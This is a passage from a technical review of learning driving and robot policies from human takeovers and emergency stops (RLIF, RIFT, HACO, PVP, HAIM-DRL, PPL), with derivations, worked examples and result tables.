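which is linear in d. Policies with the same intervention rate therefore lie on a flat surface that cuts through the polytope, and lower rates correspond to parallel surfaces further along. The last surface that still touches the polytope meets it at a corner, along an edge or across a whole side. Each of these is called a *face*, and the one reached here contains all the policies with the fewest interventions.

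How large this face is depends on the supervisor. If there is a single best policy and the supervisor intervenes whenever an action differs from it, the face shrinks to one point. If the supervisor objects only to one particular action in one particular state, the face contains a huge variety of policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure *informativeness* by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face,

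$$\sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal D_{\min}}\langle d-d',\,r^*\rangle,$$

where D_min is the face, r\* is the true reward, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. A small difference means that the interventions are highly informative, since any policy that avoids them is nearly as good as any other. The formula includes the true reward, so it clarifies what RLIF needs but can't tell a practitioner whether a particular supervisor provides it.

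### Why RLIF falls back on randomness

When many policies earn the same total, something else has to decide between them. RLPD is a form of *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which pays a small bonus for varying one's actions:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\bigr)\right],\qquad H[\pi(\cdot\mid s)]=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

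H is the entropy, which is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and largest for one that chooses evenly among all its options. α sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose that at least one policy draws no interventions. As the entropy bonus becomes very small compared with the −1 penalty, the learner first rules out every action that draws an intervention or leads to a state where one is unavoidable. The remaining actions all earn 0, so the entropy bonus alone decides between them, and the learner chooses the most varied behaviour that draws no interventions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that RLIF in this limit is equivalent to maximum-entropy learning with zero reward on the task with the ruled-out actions removed.

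For example, suppose a car takes one step, in which it can reach its goal, park or leave the road, and the supervisor intervenes only if it leaves the road. Because there is only one step, the visitation is the probability of each action, so the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. The face with the fewest interventions is the edge between reaching the goal and parking. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and parking is worth 0, policies on this edge differ in value by as much as 1.

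| | Reach the goal | Park | Leave the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After learning from interventions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Prior learned from demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After learning from interventions | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

RLIF corresponds to the uniform prior, and its policy parks half the time. If the car already has a policy that prefers the goal, as in the lower half of the table, it is better to remove the forbidden action and keep the remaining probabilities in proportion by dividing 0.6 and 0.3 by 0.9.

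### RIFT keeps close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), applies this idea to tasks with many steps. It starts from a *prior policy* π₀, often one that copies demonstrations, and maximises

$$J_{\text{INT}}(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\varphi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right].$$

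The first term is the penalty for interventions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and ω sets how much that matters. In the one-step example the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\varphi(a)/\omega}.$$

With ω = 1, the probability of leaving the road falls from 0.10 to 0.04. With ω = 0.1, it is practically zero, and the result matches the last row of the table. For longer tasks, RIFT with a very small ω is equivalent to maximum-entropy learning with reward log π₀(a|s), so the prior replaces the missing task reward.

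RIFT provably doesn't raise the intervention rate above the prior's. The divergence is zero for the prior itself and can't be negative for any other policy, so a policy with more interventions than the prior would do worse on the full objective and can't be optimal. An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee this. With the informed prior in the example and a bonus of the same weight, ω = 1, the best policy leaves the road with probability 0.16, up from 0.10.

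RIFT can still pick the wrong policy from the face. In the example, it keeps the prior's two-to-one preference for reaching the goal over parking, which is a mistake if the passenger has asked the car to wait. Pronovost and colleagues prove that every selection rule has this weakness. Whenever two or more visitations avoid interventions equally well, there is some reward for which the rule's choice is not the best one.

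RIFT runs the policy until the supervisor stops it, assigns a reward of −1 to the step that prompted the stop, and updates the policy with Residual Q-Learning. This update needs only the prior's action probabilities, not the reward that produced them. For stability, the experiments used a penalty on the squared distance between the new action and the prior's instead of the divergence. On the main task, the penalty was 0.2 times the squared distance, so an action 0.5 away from the prior's reduced the reward by 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for an intervention.

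Most reinforcement learning software can treat an emergency stop as a terminal state, one with no future reward. When Pronovost and colleagues did this, the policy lost everything it could have earned after a stop, so it learned to avoid stops even without the −1, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT instead ends the attempt but still counts the estimated value of the next state. With any method that uses emergency stops, an engineer who doesn't check this setting may be adding a large hidden penalty, even though the method supposedly has no hand-written reward.

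### Landing, or never coming down

The main test was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. In one version, a simple rule stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. RIFT, which started from a policy trained on demonstrations, learned to land.

The entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, may have contributed to RLIF's behaviour. The craft can do almost anything high above the ground without being stopped, but only gentle manoeuvres are allowed close to it, so the bonus favours staying high. RLIF's behaviour also differed between training runs, as one would expect if the objective doesn't favour any particular way of avoiding the ground.

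With another rule, based only on horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes crashed, because crashing did not trigger an intervention and the prior was not good enough to prevent every crash. In a further test, Pronovost and colleagues widened the rule so that it would also have stopped the expert. RIFT came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and circled back for a second attempt if the first one failed. So staying near the prior does not limit RIFT to behaviour that someone has already shown it.

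In the remaining Lunar Lander tests, the supervisor intervened when an action's value fell too far below that of the best action. Pronovost and colleagues delayed these interventions or made them unreliable, and measured how often the policy then landed successfully by itself.

| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
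| Misses a due stop with probability 0.99 per step | 20% | 95% |
| False stop in about 90% of good attempts | 67% | 91% |
| False stop in about 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's figures vary between runs by 14 to 25 percentage points in most rows, so small changes in them are weak evidence of a real effect. A late stop puts the −1 penalty on the wrong action. RLIF learns only from this penalty, whereas RIFT also uses the prior to constrain its policy. Missed stops do less harm than false ones because they only weaken the average penalty. False stops also cut attempts short, so the learner gets little data on how landings end. When nearly every good attempt ended in a false stop, RIFT lost its advantage.

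Every intervention in these tests had the same delay, which is easier to learn from than the varying delays of real people. All the supervisors were simulated, and the value-based ones relied on an optimal policy trained with the task's own reward. Pronovost and colleagues explain that they could not have controlled human supervisors precisely enough to test the theory. Training ran for 2.5 million steps, about 80 times as long as the HACO session with a person at the wheel. RIFT therefore has not yet been shown to work with the amount of feedback a person can give.

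The objection to RLIF is also less serious when the supervisor intervenes over lack of progress as well as danger. In the peg task, an attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator intervened whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly. An arm that hovered harmlessly above the hole would have drawn an intervention, so few useless policies could have avoided one. The eight people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded also tended to step in when progress stalled or reversed. A safety driver who reacts only to danger provides much less information, because a policy that keeps the car parked would not prompt an intervention.

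To check that RIFT's advantage comes from what the prior knows about the task, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior from scratch on the intervention signal alone, without demonstrations. It landed in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate. Information about what to do must come from a source other than the stops, such as demonstrations, the supervisor's corrections or a signal that marks success.

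## Learning values from overridden and corrective actions

A takeover provides some of the information that an emergency stop lacks. While the person drives, the network keeps proposing actions. At each step, the computer records two actions for the same situation s, the person's action a_h, which the car carries out, and the network's action a_n, which it does not. If the network proposed staying in the lane in front of a cone and the person braked, the pair suggests that braking was better there.

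When a person overrides the network, for example by braking, HG-DAgger keeps the person's action a_h and discards the network's proposed action a_n. HACO and PVP use both actions. They train a value function Q so that Q(s,a_h) is higher than Q(s,a_n) in state s, and they train the policy to choose actions with a high Q. EIL also ranks the person's action above the alternatives, but it cannot pass values back to earlier steps. HACO and PVP do this with temporal-difference learning without a reward term.

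### HACO's three objectives

Li and colleagues train HACO's policy to maximise

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\,Q(s,a)+\alpha H[\pi(\cdot\mid s)]-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Q is the proxy value, and H is again the entropy of the policy π, weighted by α. Q^int is the expected future cost of takeovers.

The proxy value comes from the pairs of actions. For each recorded step, training minimises

$$I(s,a_n)\,\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr],$$

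where I is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. If Q currently gives holding the lane 0.4 and braking 0.1, the loss is 0.3. Training lowers the first number and raises the second, and it goes on widening the gap after braking has come out ahead.

The entropy term is there to help values spread. If the car rarely reaches the situations that carry a high proxy value, temporal-difference learning has few recorded paths along which to pass that value back. Varied driving produces more of these paths, and the person limits the variation by overriding anything dangerous. Q then moves towards the target

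$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr],$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ an action that the policy might take there. There is no reward in this target. During a long stretch without takeovers, the entropy bonus is the only new number that enters the update, so for that stretch HACO, like RLIF, favours varied behaviour for its own sake.

The third objective, a low takeover cost, is necessary because Q describes a car driven by both the network and a person, so an action can have a high Q because the person will correct the mistake afterwards. When Li and colleagues removed the cost, the trained network drove straight at the edge of the road and never reached its destination, whereas the full method had an 83 per cent success rate.

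### Why the cost depends on an angle

HACO's takeover cost is

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so the cost ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. For example, an action can be two numbers, the first for steering and the second for the pedals, with negative values of the second for braking. If the network proposes (0.2, 0.6), a slight turn while accelerating, and the person takes over with (0.2, −0.8), the cosine is −0.84 and the cost is 1.84.

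Now suppose the person takes over a second late, when the network has already begun to brake with (0.1, −0.5). The angle between the actions is about three degrees and the cost is 0.001. A fixed cost of 1 would have penalized the network even though it was already braking. Li and colleagues give this as the reason the car in their fixed-cost test never left its starting point. That test and the one without any takeover cost were single runs, but both failed completely.

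The angle between two actions doesn't measure their strength. If the network brakes with (0, −0.1) and the person slams on the brakes with (0, −1), the actions point in the same direction, so the takeover carries no penalty, even though braking too gently can cause a crash. The proxy value alone has to correct that mistake.

HACO charges the cost only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the network's action at that step prompted the person to intervene. Once the person is driving, the network's later proposals have no effect on the car. Charging for them would also make the penalty depend on how long the person chose to hold the wheel. At a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a takeover of 50 steps would cost 39.5 instead of 1. A separate temporal-difference update carries the single charge back to earlier actions:

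$$Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')\bigr].$$

This is an ordinary value function with a cost in place of a reward. HACO therefore uses no task reward, but its designers did write a formula for how bad each takeover is.

### PVP's labels of +1 and −1

PVP drops both the entropy term and the separate takeover cost. Peng and colleagues give the two actions in each pair fixed targets and minimise

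$$\bigl[Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr]^2+\bigl[Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr]^2$$

over the steps under human control. To this they add a temporal-difference loss over all recorded steps, whoever was driving:

$$\bigl[Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]^2.$$

Here a is the action the car carried out. The algorithm runs on standard reinforcement learning software. For steering and pedals, Peng and colleagues used TD3, which trains a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. For a grid world with a few discrete moves, they used DQN, which picks the action with the highest Q.

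PVP labels every step of a takeover, including steps where the network's proposal was good. Suppose the danger has passed, the person is still driving, and the network proposes exactly what the person does. The same action then has targets of +1 and −1, so the loss on these labels is smallest at Q = 0, instead of the +1 it would have if the network had proposed something different. HACO's loss cancels out in this case, and AIM, the robot-gated method described earlier, labels the learner's action only if it differs enough from the person's.

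PVP also begins with some ordinary demonstrations. Peng and colleagues advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two drives before letting the network take part. The +1 labels therefore cover some normal driving as well as rescues.

### How far a label reaches

Suppose a person brakes for a cone and the network has learned Q = 1 for that action. The step before it led to a state whose best action is worth 1, so its target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The step before that gets 0.98. After many updates, the value n steps earlier is 0.99ⁿ:

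| Steps before the labelled action | Time at ten steps a second | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 second | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.37 |
| 500 | 50 seconds | 0.01 |

The network can thus learn that its driving ten seconds before the cone leads to a good outcome, even if it has never received a label there. For a car that stays parked and is never corrected, the target gives Q = 0.99Q, so Q must be 0. This is an advantage over RLIF, in which parking and good driving can both earn the maximum.

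The −1 spreads to earlier states less readily than the +1. Temporal-difference learning passes back the value of the best action in the next state. In front of the cone, the best action is the person's braking, which has a value of +1, so the approach to the cone gets 0.99 even though the overridden action keeps its −1. TD3 uses the policy's own choice instead of an exact maximum, so the negative value does spread backwards while the policy still prefers the bad action. Once the policy has learned to brake, the positive value replaces it.

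So PVP can score a path to an emergency that the person handled well higher than a quiet road with no labels nearby. Its labels teach the network what to do at the cone, but do little to teach it to choose another lane ten seconds earlier. Like methods that copy corrections, PVP can therefore learn to recover without learning to avoid, though the problem is milder.

### Why the labels are not rewards

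Peng and colleagues explain that using +1 and −1 as rewards in an unmodified algorithm fails because a temporal-difference update needs to know the state that followed an action. The record contains the state that followed the person's action but not the one that would have followed the overridden action, and trying the overridden action on a road to find out could be dangerous.

The only remaining reward was +1 for the person's actions. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful, because it could earn the most by driving badly enough to keep the person in control. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 100 if the person never hands back control. If 1 is instead used as a label for the value itself, the value stays at 1 however long the takeover lasts.

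RLIF's takeover-based reward avoids this difficulty. It assigns −1 to the last action the policy carried out before an intervention, and the state that followed that action is recorded.

### The link to conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) is a method for learning from a fixed dataset. An ordinary value function can overestimate actions that rarely appear in the data, and the policy then picks those actions because of the errors. CQL counteracts this by lowering the values of actions the policy would choose and raising the values of actions in the data. The same idea applies to takeovers by lowering the value of the network's proposed action and raising the value of the person's action.

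HACO uses this loss almost directly. Multiplying out PVP's loss shows how it is related:

$$Q(s,a_h)^2+Q(s,a_n)^2+2+2\bigl[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is HACO's loss, and PVP adds the squared terms. HACO's loss is −2 when the person's action has a value of 1 and the network's has a value of −1, and it improves to −200 when the values are 100 and −100. PVP's loss is zero at 1 and −1 but rises to 19,602 at 100 and −100.

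HACO's temporal-difference update limits the value of the person's action, since the car carried that action out. If the two losses have equal weight, the value settles where (y − Q)² − Q is smallest, at Q = y + ½. This has the same effect as a hidden reward of 0.5 for every step under human control, worth 50 in total if the person never hands back control, which may explain why HACO needs a takeover cost. In PVP, the corresponding value is (y + 1)/2, which cannot exceed 1 as long as y doesn't. HACO's formula sets no lower limit on the value of the overridden action, which the car never carried out.

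Peng and colleagues tested the difference in CARLA by putting the CQL loss into PVP and changing nothing else. The success rate fell from 73 to 27 per cent. The learned values became much larger, and the values of the network's own actions became hard to tell apart from those of the actions the car carried out.

### Balanced buffers

As the network improves, takeovers become rare and recordings of its own driving accumulate. If training draws examples at random from all the recordings, corrections make up a shrinking share of each batch. Peng and colleagues noticed that a car sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the person had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so few recorded steps show it.

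PVP therefore stores the steps under human control in one buffer and the network's own steps in another, and draws half of every batch from each. IWR uses the same balance for copying. In CARLA, a batch had 128 examples and a run had 24,000 steps. When Peng and colleagues switched the balancing off, people were in control for 2,800 steps. With 2,800 human steps out of 24,000, an average unbalanced batch drawn at the end of a run would contain about 15 human steps, compared with 64 in a balanced batch.

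### What happens when parts are removed

Peng and colleagues tested versions of PVP with one part removed or changed. People used a keyboard in MetaDrive and a steering wheel in CARLA.

| Version | Simulator | Steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | MetaDrive | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| No value propagation | MetaDrive | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| Environment's reward added | MetaDrive | 12,800 | 75.5% |
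| Full PVP | CARLA | 6,600 | 73% |
| No balanced buffers | CARLA | 2,800 | 33% |
| No buffer of the network's own driving | CARLA | 4,200 | 33% |
| CQL loss | CARLA | 8,000 | 27% |
| Randomly varying policy | CARLA | 12,300 | 20% |
| Environment's reward added | CARLA | 4,400 | 47% |

Removing value propagation had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by about 64 percentage points. The network then learned only from the labelled pairs, with almost as much human control as before. Removing the network's own driving data also hurt performance a lot. Those steps are unlabelled, but they show how one situation leads to the next, and without them the labels can spread only within the stretches that people drove.

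The effect of balancing is less certain. Without it, the network trained on the human control steps less often, but people also supplied less than half as many of them. The randomly varying policy used a different learning algorithm, so its row reflects that change as well as the randomness.

Only the full versions have a reported spread between runs, which is 4 percentage points in MetaDrive and 8 in CARLA. The other versions appear to have been run once each, with one person. A fall from 86 to 22 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the ten-point difference between PVP with and without the environment's reward could easily be due to the person or the session.

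### Is a reward needed?

PVP reached 86 per cent success without receiving the environment's reward, so a network can learn to drive from takeovers without a hand-written reward, at least in this simulator. The comparison with the version that received the reward is harder to interpret.

That version succeeded less often in both simulators, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. It crashed less in MetaDrive, with 30 crashes during training compared with an average of 77 for PVP, and 0.77 crashes per test drive compared with 0.90. The reward may therefore have made the car more careful but less likely to arrive, though there were too few runs to firmly establish either difference.

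How the reward is added may matter as much as what it rewards. MetaDrive gives one point for each metre of progress. A car at 36 km/h covers a metre per step, which adds up to a discounted value of about 100, while PVP's labels pull the value of the person's action towards 1. The paper does not mention rescaling the reward, and if nobody rescaled it, the two losses conflicted. A smaller or better designed reward might have helped. The experiment shows that this particular reward did not raise success when added in this way, but it does not show that rewards are unnecessary.

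A score also influenced the results outside the algorithm. Peng and colleagues told participants the goal and how the simulator computes success and route completion, so participants could use those criteria when they took over. The researchers also tested several saved versions of each network and reported the best one. Someone training a car without any measure of success would need another way to choose which version to keep.

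### HAIM-DRL adds a cost for disturbing traffic

A supervisor looking out for collisions may not notice the drivers behind, who have to brake every time the car does. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, keep HACO's proxy value, entropy term and takeover cost and add a cost for disturbing the traffic behind. They predict how the following cars will respond with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. If Δv is the predicted change in the followers' average speed, the cost is

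$$C^{\text{dist}}=1-e^{-\Delta v}.$$

HAIM-DRL applies a penalty only when the car's acceleration first crosses a set threshold, so small adjustments are not penalized. A separate value function adds up future penalties, and the policy learns to keep the total low.

As printed, the formula has the wrong sign for its purpose. Huang and colleagues describe a cost that grows with the size of the deviation, but if the followers slow down by 0.5 metres per second, Δv is −0.5 and the cost is −0.65, which is a bonus. Using the absolute value of Δv would give a cost of 0.39, which fits their description.

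Huang and colleagues report that removing this cost left success at 85 per cent but raised the disturbance rate from 0.023 to 0.035, so including the cost reduced the rate by about a third. (Their main results give the lower figure as 0.0023, but the accompanying text gives a rate of around 0.02, so 0.023 is probably right.) The measure favours the method, because the simulator flags a disturbance at the same acceleration threshold that triggers the cost. The simulated drivers also follow the same model that HAIM-DRL uses to predict them, and real drivers will follow it less closely.

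Huang and colleagues also repeated Li and colleagues' tests of the takeover cost. The success rate was 2 per cent both with a fixed cost and with no cost. These results support the original findings but may not be an independent check. In a third test, with infrequent takeovers, both papers report a success rate of 39.7 per cent and almost identical other scores, which is surprising for separate sessions with people.

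Engineers chose HAIM-DRL's disturbance formula, its threshold and its weight against the proxy value, although the paper calls the method reward-free. Training minimises the result at every step where it applies. These are the kinds of choices that go into a hand-written reward, but they are limited to one aspect of driving that takeovers are unlikely to cover.

### PVP4Real copies the person as well

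PVP influences the policy only through Q. Until Q ranks actions sensibly, the policy has poor guidance, even in a situation where the person has just shown it what to do. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, add behaviour cloning to fill this gap. Their method, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's labels, value propagation and balanced buffers, and trains the policy to minimise

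$$-\mathbb E\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[I(s)\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\bigr],$$

where a is the action the policy chooses. The first term favours actions with a high proxy value, and the second makes the person's recorded action more probable.

The extra term matters most when data are scarce. The researchers trained real robots to follow a person and to drive along a corridor, using about 2,000 steps for each task, or about seven minutes of supervision at five steps a second. In MetaDrive, PVP4Real needed less expert control than PVP, but the supervisor there was a network that had learned from a hand-written reward over 20 million steps. It took over whenever its own probability of choosing the learner's action was below 0.05.

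Copying also brings back some of the weaknesses of HG-DAgger. The second term pulls the policy towards a person's clumsy correction even where Q has learned to assign a higher value to a better action. The paper does not test PVP4Real with a poor supervisor, so it is unclear how much the value function can compensate.

### What the proxy value does not measure

PVP's proxy values depend on how near the car is to a situation in which a person once acted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these values do not estimate true values, because no reward ties them to an outcome, so a value of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of arriving safely. A stretch of road that the network has always driven well may have a low value because nobody took over near it. Comparing actions within one situation is more meaningful than comparing situations with each other, though temporal-difference learning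 does both.

The labels also don't record how serious a mistake was. Participants in the PVP experiments could intervene because of danger, because the car broke a traffic rule, or because they would have driven differently. An action that would have hit another car and a lane change that the driver found slightly late both get −1. HACO's takeover cost varies, but it depends on the angle between the agent's action and the human's, which can be large in a harmless disagreement and small just before a crash.

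HACO's proxy values partly reflect the supervisor's habits. Li and colleagues plotted these values with a simulated car placed at different points on a map. The values were low around a merging vehicle and a row of traffic cones. Where the car could pass another vehicle safely on either side, they were much higher on the right, the side the supervisor preferred. A reader can't tell this preference from a judgement about safety using the plot alone.

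A method like PVP may also assign −1 to an action that was not a mistake, since the people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded tended to react to stalled or reversed progress and not to the latest action. When a person loses patience with a hovering arm, the −1 goes to whatever the arm was about to do at that moment. The +1 on the person's action is no more reliable, since in the same recordings that action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. For robot arms, 30 to 48 per cent of the pairs might therefore teach the wrong ranking. Some of those corrections may only have followed a different strategy, as noted earlier, but the figure is a serious problem for a loss that treats every correction as right. Peng and colleagues list the assumption that people always demonstrate desired actions among PVP's limitations. They propose penalising bad demonstrations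 with a sparse cost function in the training environment, which means writing part of a reward by hand.

Nor does PVP's theory fill the gap. Peng and colleagues prove that, during supervised training, the discounted number of actions that go against the person's intentions is at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\varepsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

As in Li and colleagues' safety analysis, κ limits how often the supervisor lets an undesired action through, ε limits how often the supervisor performs one, and ψ is the takeover rate. With κ and ε both at 0.001, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.137. The formula does not include the proxy value, so the same bound would hold even if the network learned nothing. The bound no longer applies once the supervisor leaves.

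## Turning takeovers into preferences

PVP and HACO use each pair of overridden and corrective actions to train a value function. A policy can also learn directly from the pairs through *preference learning*, which trains on comparisons. Here, each pair is a comparison in which the person's action is treated as better than the network's. Developers of language models collect comparisons by asking people to choose between two answers, while a supervisor at the wheel produces them by driving.

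Treating a takeover as a comparison requires a weaker assumption than copying it. HG-DAgger copies the human's correction, so the correction has to be the right action, but a comparison only requires it to be better than the action the network proposed. For example, a driver who brakes too hard for a cone has still done better than a network that ignored it.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

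The older way to learn from comparisons has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model r, assuming that people prefer action a⁺ to action a⁻ with probability

$$P(a^+\succ a^-\mid s)=\sigma\bigl(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then maximises this reward, minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. For a single decision, the best policy has the same form as RIFT's:

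$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this formula backwards. Solving it for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the state, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right).$$

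Some variants leave out the reference policy, so that nobody has to train one:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\bigr).$$

The car holds its lane with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.1. If it proposes holding its lane and the person brakes, then with β = 1, σ is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 1/7, and the loss is log 7, or 1.95. If training swaps the probabilities of holding and braking, σ rises to 6/7 and the loss falls to 0.15. A smaller β makes the loss flatter. With β = 0.1, the same swap lowers the loss only from 0.79 to 0.61, and training keeps widening the gap between the two actions, as it does with HACO's loss.

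The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A car that brakes with probability 0.06, holds its lane with probability 0.01 and swerves with probability 0.93 also has a loss of 0.15, even though nobody approved of swerving. A reference policy doesn't prevent this, because its probabilities are fixed. Comparisons therefore work best alongside a loss that trains the policy to copy the correction.

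### Predicting where the overridden action would have led

A supervisor who takes over early keeps the car out of danger, but the recordings then contain few of the dangerous states where the policy most needs guidance. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with predictions. Its method, PPL, comes from the same team as AIM.

Once a second, or every ten steps, the policy proposes an action, and a predictor calculates where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps. The screen shows the predicted path as a row of dots. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over.

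At each step of the takeover, the computer stores the person's action a_h as an example to copy. It also predicts the next L states that would follow from repeating a_n, the action the policy currently proposes. It then records the comparison "a_h is better than a_n" for the current state and each of the L predicted states. Training minimises the preference loss, which uses no reference policy, over all these comparisons, plus the behaviour-cloning loss over the recorded corrections.

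With L = 4, the setting for driving, a one-second takeover produces ten actions to copy and 50 comparisons, 40 of them in predicted states. PPL uses these comparisons to apply a correction to the states that would have followed without it, whereas PVP carries information from the correction back to the states before it. PPL's four predicted steps cover only 5.6 metres at 50 km/h.

### Choosing how far ahead to look

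If L is too small, the comparisons miss dangerous states that the policy may later reach by itself. If L is too large, the person's action no longer suits the predicted states. Suppose a driver steers left to pass a cone. A few steps along the predicted path, steering left is still better than going straight. Further along, the car would be past the cone, and steering left would only take it into the next lane.

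Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the learned policy's total reward J(π_n) falls short of the person's, J(π_h):

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)\le\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\log 2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right).$$

Here δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits, and δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from the actions the person and the policy would choose in those states. Both run from 0 to 1. Increasing L lowers δ_dist and raises δ_pref. U is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, M limits how much their log-probabilities can differ, and ε is the policy's remaining training error.

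The bound explains the trade-off but gives no useful limit for driving. The shortfall can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below 1. With continuous sensor readings, any finite list of stored states counts as completely different from the range of states a policy can visit, so δ_dist equals 1 and the bracket is at least 2.

The best L therefore has to come from experiments. In MetaDrive, success peaked at L = 4 and declined with longer horizons. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000.

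### What PPL achieved

Five students supervised the training in MetaDrive, with 10,000 steps for each method.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

This is a short budget. PVP reached 86 per cent with 40,000 steps in the original PVP experiments, so the table shows how quickly each method learns, not how well it can eventually perform.

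Tests with a trained network as supervisor better isolate the effect of the learning algorithm, because the network used the same forecast and takeover rule with every method. PPL reached a success rate of 80 per cent after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of them under expert control. PVP reached 56 per cent after 10,000 steps, 2,500 of them under expert control. The supervising network succeeded in 83 per cent of drives.

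The two manipulation tasks also used trained networks as supervisors, which took over when the predicted task reward fell below a threshold. The policy never received that reward, but the reward helped determine which comparisons the policy learned from. In wiping marks off a table, PPL reached 80 per cent success with 200 expert steps, and PVP reached 58 per cent with 2,300. In placing a metal ring over a peg, PPL succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts and PVP in 35 per cent, each using about 48,000 expert steps.

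PPL needed both of its losses in MetaDrive. With the trained network supervising, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of drives, copying alone in 42 per cent and comparisons alone in 4 per cent. Copying the supervisor's action in the predicted states, instead of comparing it with the policy's, gave 36 per cent, no better than leaving those states out. This supports the idea that comparing actions assumes less than copying them. An action that fits a predicted state poorly is a bad example to copy, but it may still be better than the policy's action, which was leading to a crash.

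DPO with a reference policy reached 80 per cent, but that reference policy had learned from 10,000 expert demonstrations.

PPL used the simulator itself as its predictor, so its predictions were exact. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, and the success rate in MetaDrive fell only from 81 to 78 per cent. They did not try a similarly simple model of a gripper touching a ring. They ran all their experiments in simulation, and they list as a limitation the method's assumption that the expert always knows and performs the best correction.

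### Learning from silence

PPL draws comparisons only from takeovers, although most steps pass without one. EIL treats the steps without a takeover as good enough. MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, calculates how surprising it would be for the person not to take over.

Their formula for the probability of a takeover, described earlier, depends on the values Q that the person assigns to actions. To avoid having to know Q, they assume that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q. Differences in value then equal differences in log-probability, much as in DPO. The policy π_θ that they are training can stand in for the person's, which gives

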